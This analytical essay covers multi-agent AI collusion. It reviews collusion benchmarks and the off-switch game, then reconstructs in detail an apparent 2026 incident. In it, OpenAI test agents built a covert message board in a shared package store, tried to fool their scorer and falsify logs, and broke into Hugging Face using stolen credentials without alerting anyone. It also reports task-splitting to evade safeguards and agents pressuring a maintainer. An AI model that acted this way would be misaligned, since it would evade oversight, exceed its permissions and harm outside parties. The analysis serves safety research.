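Competing sellers each stand to gain from a cartel, but a team such as the invoice agents has one shared goal, so no member has a legitimate reason to put a subgroup first. Researchers can therefore measure collusion more easily, by comparing what the team achieved with what it normally achieves. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) uses small cooperative tasks built for this purpose.

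### Measuring collusion: Δ and λ

In each task, every agent controls some of the choices, such as which piece of work it takes on, and a formula turns everyone's choices into one score for the team. The researchers tell all the agents to maximise that score. A coalition is two or more agents that can coordinate their choices. It colludes by Δ if

team score in normal operation − team score with the coalition's choices ≥ Δ

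The formal definition measures a team's loss against the best possible score. Language models often fall short of that score, so Nakamura and colleagues instead use the score the team reaches without collusion. A team that is merely bad at its task therefore doesn't count as colluding. But two agents that happen to make an unusually bad mistake would still count, because Δ measures the loss whatever its cause.

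A second number, λ (lambda), describes the reason. It is the weight an agent puts on the coalition's goal:

value of a plan = (1 − λ) × value to the team + λ × value to the coalition

An agent with λ = 0 cares only about the team, and one with λ = 1 only about the coalition. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the coalition, while plan Y is worth 7 to the team and 8 to the coalition. Then

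value of X = 10(1 − λ) + 2λ = 10 − 8λ

value of Y = 7(1 − λ) + 8λ = 7 + λ

The two are equal at λ = 1/3. Above that, the coalition's members switch to Y and the team loses 3 points, so Δ is 3. The loss is the same at λ = 0.4 as at λ = 1, and there is no loss at λ = 0.3. Someone who sees only this one choice can therefore tell only whether the agents' λ is above or below 1/3.

Auditors use λ to describe language models, which don't calculate it themselves. The specified λ is the weight set by an agent's instructions, and the empirical λ is the weight auditors infer from its messages and actions. Nakamura and colleagues define unprompted collusion as a specified λ of 0 with an empirical λ above 0. The empirical λ can also be lower than the specified λ, when agents are told to collude but their actions show little sign of it.

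Prompt injection and emergent coordination both work by raising λ, as the hidden sentence and the joint bonus did in the invoice team. Agents switch from X to Y once λ passes 1/3, whatever raised it, so an auditor can't tell the cause from the choice alone and would have to look at what the agents had read. The specified λ also has to cover every instruction in the context window, including injected ones. If it covered only the operator's instructions, every successful injection would count as unprompted collusion.

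### A private channel for two ordinary agents

Nakamura and colleagues used three environments. In the hospital environment, most agents run departments such as surgery or radiology and schedule patients, while one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies. In Jira, named after a program for tracking software work, each agent claims one task, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same one. In the third, agents schedule meetings. The agents talk for several rounds before they act.

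The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted runs, two randomly chosen agents also got a private channel, with the same instructions as in the control runs and no hint that they should collude. In the prompted runs, the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward as a secret coalition.

The researchers measured collusion in two ways. The first, coalition advantage, is based on actions. It is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members, where an agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the outside agents each missed out on 5 points and the members each missed out on 2, the coalition advantage is 3. For the second, GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

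| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Told to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% of models (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these results that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, even without being told to.

### Is eleven out of nineteen a lot?

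If the private channel had no effect, and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time. Luck could therefore easily explain the unprompted result, but it is a poor explanation for the prompted one.

The researchers' own tests, in an appendix, lead to much the same conclusion. Across the 19 models, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect or even reduced it. The judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71 that excludes zero, so the messages did change.

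The appendix also contradicts the main text, where Nakamura and colleagues say that a private channel mostly leads to hidden collusion, which shows in actions but not in messages. The appendix's statistics instead show a change in messages and no reliable change in actions. The main text's reading depends on uneven thresholds, because Nakamura and colleagues counted any rise in advantage but required the judge's score to rise by a full point.

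Half a point on the judge's scale is also a small change. On the simplest of its three scoring guides, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message that the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which a manager would welcome as good teamwork. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since on 36 transcripts it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

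Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of task versions for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, from 10 to 50. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This is the best evidence in the study that a private channel alone can change what agents do. But they picked this model because its advantage rose a lot in the first runs, and picking a model that way tends to make it look more collusive than it is. They call the result exploratory.

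Even a solid rise in advantage would be hard to interpret. Two agents with an extra channel can exchange more messages than the others, which should help them avoid clashes over tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. A fairer control would give the two agents an extra channel that everyone else could read.

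It also isn't clear that the team lost anything. Δ was meant to measure harm to the team, but Nakamura and colleagues allow other measures in its place, and the 57.89% figure uses coalition advantage. They report that the unprompted runs affected the team's overall result less than the prompted ones did. Two agents that benefit themselves without undermining the team's goal or breaking its rules aren't colluding in the sense used here. The experiment shows that private channels change how agents talk and suggests that at least one small model may use them for its own benefit, but it doesn't show that most models collude unprompted.

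### Powerful roles, persuasion and plans that came to nothing

Agents told to collude did much better when one of them controlled something the others needed. In the hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves without hurting the overall result, and others to favour themselves regardless. When the coalition included the provisioner, its members' regret was only 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they usually did better than the other agents. The whole team's regret was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as with no collusion (Δ was close to zero), so anyone watching only the team's results would have missed the collusion.

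Coalitions made up only of departments had fewer options. When they tried to stay unnoticed, their own regret was 0.2 to 0.32. Coalitions that included the provisioner and were told to damage the team at any cost to themselves raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3. Without the provisioner, the team's regret was 0.13 to 0.2 for the GPT models and only 0.07 for Kimi-K2. These figures come from only five versions of the task, but the pattern makes sense and resembles the finding that a hijacked orchestrator does the most damage.

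The evidence on persuasion is weaker. In Jira, the coalition tried three tactics on the other agents: presenting a poor choice as the helpful one, claiming authority, and offering favours in return. Nakamura and colleagues report that at least one tactic reduced the coalition's regret in all but one of nine combinations of model and network layout. A result this good would occur by luck in about 30% of such experiments, because with three tactics, at least one would beat the control about three-quarters of the time even if none had any effect. In the detailed results, the coalition's average regret fell in 13 of 27 comparisons and rose in 14.

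Claiming authority and trading favours sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same attractive task, raising the coalition's regret to as much as 2.65 and 2.77 times the control level. The tactics worked best in a star layout, where every agent connects only to one in the centre. Regret fell in seven of nine comparisons in that layout.

Agents could spread lies about a colleague more easily than they could benefit from them. In the meeting environment, several agents falsely claimed that one person was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the team's overall score fell less than the spread of the belief would suggest. When each liar picked a different victim, fewer agents believed the lies, but the score fell more.

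Some coalitions made plans and then didn't follow them. In Jira, Kimi-K2 agents discussed how to benefit themselves but often chose tasks that didn't. Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders choose first, to check whether other agents had been taking the good tasks. This made little difference, so the colluders were passing up better tasks that were available. An instruction to maximise the coalition's reward worked better than longer ones that urged the agents to deceive and manipulate.

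This agrees with TAMAS, in which two agents told to collude rarely both acted. Across the 19 models, there was no significant link between how collusive the messages looked and how much advantage the coalition gained, so a transcript full of plans to collude is weak evidence of harm. But models may get better at carrying out such plans as they get better at other teamwork, and an auditor who dismissed the plans today would have to notice that improvement.

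### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Nakamura and colleagues looked for agents that put a subgroup ahead of the team. A team can also misbehave when all its members pursue the goal they were given. Anderson's conclusion that safe agents can form an unsafe group applies here too. One of his examples is GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, according to a November 2025 disclosure by Anthropic. The group had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Dividing the work this way got around safeguards that might have stopped a single agent asked to do the whole job.

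An attacker designed that division of labour, but in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary teams have a similar problem. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a consulting proposal for a scenario based on cases in which American regulators had taken action against a company. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

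The researchers scored each result for business success and for ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, it was the share of misinformation it recommended or of sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics.

Refusals got a perfect ethics score, but single agents' higher refusal rate accounted for only about 22% of the gap between their proposals' ethics scores and those of teams. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also saw a gap, scoring single agents at 0.72 and teams at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that did the main grading gave 0.85 and 0.42, so it probably exaggerated the difference somewhat.

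Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. Dividing the work gave agents narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, and these agents rarely considered whether the whole proposal was ethical. Agents with a broader view raised concerns, but the others ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents who raised them. On the software team, one agent proposed a way to maximise misinformation and asked a second for approval. The second agent approved the proposal without comment, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

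The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

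With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings and stayed the same in the third. Sonnet 4 had a large gap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because its single agents also scored low on ethics. The researchers chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary team would misbehave.

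Shen and colleagues provide a clear counterexample to the idea that safe agents always make a safe group. It doesn't follow that groups are generally less safe, and the results for Opus 4.5 count against that claim. Those results also suggest that better training of single agents can make their teams safer, though not reliably.

Most of this isn't collusion, because the agents were doing what the client wanted. The harm would fall on people outside the team, such as patients and newspaper readers. λ doesn't apply because no coalition had a separate goal. Dropping the objectors from the emails was closer to collusion. The remaining agents adjusted to one another to finish proposals that the developer's rules discouraged. A single agent with the same doubts couldn't have done this, since it would have had no other agents to exclude.

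### Agents that each accept an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Researchers have studied this with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person approves the good action and blocks the bad one. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to defer to them.

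In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether the same reasoning holds for two agents. In their simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
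| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A prefers waiting (a payoff of 5) to acting (4), so A is corrigible on its own. The same is true of B. Each also does best when both wait. But if A expects B to act, A does better by acting too (3 rather than 2). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and in one of them both systems bypass their human overseers. Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs to illustrate the idea, so the example isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

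The published version uses two agents that work for the same firm and share the same payoff, which addresses the possible objection that the two countries are rivals. Each agent controls an advertising campaign and expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. A marketing manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes.

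If the second agent is off, the first slightly prefers to ask the manager, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching at once. If the second agent launches without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking.

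The example is a close call, because with an expected value just above 0.50, either agent would have launched without asking even on its own. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values, but left those results for a longer version. The failure in the advertising case also depends on the manager's mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, neither agent could do better than waiting.

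The researchers also prove that corrigibility does carry over when the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. This holds for any number of agents, because nothing the others do changes what an agent gains by waiting. A small departure from that sum can break the result. In the same setup, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.40 will wait. If acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, the action is worth 0.55 to the agent once the other has acted, so the agent no longer waits.

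This requires no coalition or hidden goal. Both advertising agents want the firm to make money, so λ is 0 for each, and an auditor looking for collusion would find none. Their problem is closer to miscoordination, since they disagree about the facts and can't discuss them. Agrawal and colleagues assume that agents choose at the same time and don't communicate. If the agents could talk, they might agree to wait, but an agent could also misrepresent what it was about to do.

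## How isolated OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face together

The advertising agents in the off-switch game fail partly because they can't communicate with each other. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which tens of thousands of agents were also supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted an instruction, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to work together.

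Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote and reasoned between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other, OpenAI's technical report, covers the earlier warning signs and the damage.

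### Tasks that nobody could solve

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Other ways of getting the flag don't count. But in an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks, the flaw can't be used to get the flag. The benchmark's developers included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, so an agent with an impossible task had plenty of time to look for another way.

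Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store that ran on a program called Artifactory. All the agents shared one copy, and Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another. An agent that searched the store for a way to cheat could therefore see what other agents had fetched.

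About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

### Notes in a package store

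Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the package store asking anyone who found the note to upload the file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store, so they could do this without breaking any security control.

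By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen some of the activity. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages. All the agents still shared the new copy, and many of the tasks were still impossible.

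Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the flawed part's output without using it. The agent had already found that it could create folders in the store. It now realised that a folder's name could carry a message, so it posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

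This was an unsanctioned channel, meaning a way for agents to communicate that the system's designers didn't intend. Other agents had started a different board in the same store about five hours earlier. The founder of the main board didn't know about it, so agents came up with the idea at least twice within a day.

If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of them. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how a typical agent would respond to a message from a stranger.

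### From asking for help to dividing the work

Within an hour of the first message, an agent had suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags, and another later confirmed it. The agents could now calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the scorer would check each agent's transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

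About ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the main coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents worked on replacing their target programs with copies they could solve, while others tried to find out how the scorer worked and interfere with it. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this.

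While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that took on its work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The coordinator had a lot of influence for an agent with no official authority, but less control than an orchestrator has, since other agents sent most of the assignments and led the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping it would probably have slowed the group down without ending its work.

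The agents also invented rules as they needed them. They posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from changing shared files, and named an owner for each piece of work. When the board became crowded, one agent created a folder for its inbox. Another agent had tried this about five hours earlier and received no messages, but this time others copied the idea. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

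Some of this organisation was superficial. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead. Another complained that someone had changed its work despite its "HOLD". At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

It is harder to judge whether the board made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent couldn't have reached alone. Their best example concerns the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see the scorer run. The board let an agent leave behind a small program that reported to the others after the agent had stopped, and one of these reports revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

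But the group hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson cites an experiment at Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where a group can do more before defenders respond.

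### The attack

On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. It asked whether anyone on the board had a login. The next morning, an agent found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal some of its files. Another agent did the same and posted a copy for everyone.

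Participation then rose quickly. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when the first agent confirmed that the trick worked. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of several coordinators that assigned the others to separate "lanes" of the attack. By then, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face.

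According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after they first ran a command there, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators. The group had not decided to stop. Wijk and colleagues don't know why these agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

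This was unprompted collusion in the behavioural sense. Each agent's instructions limited it to one flaw in one program, and the agents coordinated to get around that limit. Their conduct also clearly depended on one another's, since most of the attackers used credentials and techniques they hadn't found themselves.

### Why the agents joined

To find out why agents took part, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could list more than one reason per agent.

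| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task or other agents' records | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent assigned it, or it took a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset its target program | 25 |
| To help its peers or the group | 21 |

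OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, but the table suggests a more specific motive. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the main motive to be the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. If that is right, most of the attackers wanted a way to make the scorer accept a cheat, rather than the answer to their own task, which they could already calculate. Such a method would have worked for everyone on the board. But the two motives were often hard to separate, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

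Concern for other agents was the least common reason, so most agents seem to have joined out of self-interest. Agents sometimes used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This doesn't show that the agent would have stopped if its peers had. Only an experiment that varied the peers' behaviour could show that.

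The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One agent did stay away after it worked out that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious datasets and concluded that this was malicious activity. Another had a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to touch them because of the ethical risk, but kept using its other stolen credentials.

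The group once restrained one of its own members. An agent had found a way to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that had posted the stolen credentials and found the way into Hugging Face's server, so its objection to deceiving a person apparently didn't extend to stealing from a company.

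No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it sent the warning to the board.

### Agents that risked their own task

Many of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or destroy its target program, and either would almost certainly make the agent fail its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer tried to trigger a reset of its own environment and never posted again. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and other agents warned everyone not to try the same thing.

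Recruiters could be insistent. They often approached agents that were "poisoned", which on the board meant that they had already seen their calculated flag and so expected the scorer to reject it. One poisoned agent agreed to an experiment, then tried for two hours to put it off. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of other agents. The agent eventually reasoned that it should keep its promise, but whether it did is uncertain.

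This looks like altruism, but agents that expect to fail anyway need very little of it. Suppose an agent gives the other agents' results a weight of w and its own result a weight of 1 − w. It has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would give 100 others one extra percentage point each, or one extra pass on average. It should volunteer if

w × 1 > (1 − w) × 0.05

which is true for any w above about 0.05. With an 80% chance of passing, it would need a w above 0.44. These numbers are invented, but most of the recruits that Wijk and colleagues describe were like the first kind of agent. Even one that still had a very large budget thought that its flag had been spoiled, and called the sacrifice "rational" because its own prospects were already close to zero. The agent that invented the programs for watching the scorer deleted its own minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk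 to its score too high.

A slight preference for the group seems to have been widespread. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, seldom asked for anything in return, and didn't seem to free-ride. But they also kept telling one another that a poisoned agent could no longer pass, which made their sacrifices seem much smaller than they were. A poisoned agent could still have passed, because the scorer would have accepted a calculated flag.

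### Orders, persuasion or news

The posts that recruited other agents may have worked as inter-agent injection or by persuasion. Some closely fit the definition of injection, because an assignment from another agent is an instruction that neither OpenAI nor a user gave. The agent that tried to delay its experiment had earlier reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues also think that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told them that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents, which might explain this.

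Prompt injection works when a model treats a text as having authority it lacks, while persuasion gives the model a reason that it can weigh against its other aims and reject. By that standard, many of the recruiting posts were persuasion. Agents delayed, bargained and calculated what they would lose. A recruiter wouldn't have needed to argue that the recipient had nothing to lose if an order had been enough.

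The agents may have needed little or no persuasion to join the attack itself. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted something from the scorer. Participation rose sharply after an agent announced that the trick had worked, not after an order from the coordinator. Agents already looking for a way to cheat may have needed only that news. This could also explain why persuasion worked here but failed completely in TAMAS, where the malicious agent argued for something the others had no reason to want.

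The most likely explanation is that most agents joined because the news served a goal they already had, that persuasion mattered more for the risky experiments, and that some agents simply obeyed. Researchers could test this by returning an agent to the point just before it joined and removing either the order or the news from the post. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident.

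The self-replicating prompts described earlier replace an agent's task with the attacker's. On the board, an accurate report of a working exploit could redirect hundreds of agents without containing any instructions, so a defender who looks only for injected instructions could miss it.

### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while writing, they kept in mind that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

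The records seem fairly complete, since the investigators traced nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts. Understanding those transcripts was a bigger problem, because many ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attackers, did most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described an obviously malicious act without making the malice clear. The investigators can't rule out that it lied to them.

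The counts of agents and messages on the board come largely from text searches, so they are more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers and the findings on why agents joined, which depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

The investigation also didn't cover how training might have produced this behaviour. And because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, the attack doesn't show what the same models would do in a public product. Wijk and colleagues think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the hacking steps. It is less clear that the classifiers would have prevented the board, since the notes in May began in training runs where the agents were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file and had not been told to hack anything.

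### Coordination across runs

Agents can work together without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store. The later agents ran on a different internal model, but OpenAI reports that they used this material to regain administrator access to the store.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 has done something similar. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its cybersecurity tests of the model. As Anderson describes the findings, Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on an open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Copies of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A public repository stays online after a run ends, so wiping the test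 environment wouldn't remove the messages.

Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI incident, but it makes it harder to blame the events of July entirely on one unusual research model. However, the two companies may train their agents in similar ways, so the cases aren't fully independent.

### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He concedes that the evidence from OpenAI is mixed, but expects the tendency to strengthen as models improve.

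Anderson argues that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, because it needs more resources and is more likely to fail alone. OpenAI's agents did mostly look for help after getting stuck, but they were stuck because the test was broken, and their goal was only to pass it. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck most often will be the ambitious ones. That would be true only if impossible tasks became rare, since better models can't solve them either.

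Anderson also suggests, more tentatively, that goals drift within a group. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, ambitious goals should spread further because they make agents seek more influence. He acknowledges that this group stayed focused on its test. Its methods escalated from a request for ideas to a break-in at another company, and two-thirds of the sampled attackers had a broad interest in infrastructure or credentials, but all of this still served the test. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may also have run out of budget. Five days is also a short time to look for drift.

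The last part of the argument is that if companies keep shutting groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones will survive. Anderson says that OpenAI erased the first message board without detecting it, and that agents later built another. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as his essay, says that security staff had noticed the first board in June. The second board is also weak evidence of selection, because the agents that built it were starting fresh runs with newly assigned tasks. Another shared store and another set of impossible tasks would be enough to explain it.

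Selection only works if something carries over from one group to the next. Training could provide that link, since the research model was training while agents were using the earlier board. Anderson raises this possibility but doesn't expect a large effect, so his case for growing ambition remains mostly theoretical. A more immediate concern is that agents took administrator-level control of another company's machines just to pass a test.

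## Why agents make the same choices and follow their peers

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. An agent may also copy what it sees other agents do, or obey a message from another agent because it was trained to accept work through such messages. When hundreds of agents do the same thing, as in the attack on Hugging Face, an observer may therefore assume that they agreed to do it even if they did not.

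Suppose a company runs ten copies of the invoice team's approval agent, one in each branch office, and all ten start approving invoices that have no order number. To find out why, the company could rerun the same invoices while hiding the other branches' approvals and messages. If the agents still approve the invoices, they are making the same choice separately. If they stop, the company could show them only the other branches' approvals, to test whether they copy those, and then only the messages, to test whether they obey them.

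An experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang shows how agents can come to break the same rule by different routes. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, pairs of agents did ten tasks in a row and judged each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. The pair shared a bonus for every correct verdict. Since the agents got 85 to 94% of the tasks right, obeying the rule meant rejecting mostly correct work and losing the bonus.

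Across ten models, the researchers found collusion in 94% of the task series. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated it openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically broke the rule first, and the other followed once it saw the bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly said nothing, and each decided separately to ignore the rule. If each of those silent agents would have given the same verdict regardless of what its partner did, they weren't coordinating, although their verdicts would look the same as if they were. The rule also required evidence that no agent could send, so the 94% is a poor estimate of how often agents break rules they are able to follow.

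### The same model in the same situation

The clearest examples of agents separately making the same choice come from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

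Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the program around it and the text in their context window. When all three match, agents tend to act alike without agreeing to, even if they have countless options. The agents in the game experiment started at the same moment, so they probably didn't copy the branch name from one another. If one had picked another name, the rest would presumably have kept theirs.

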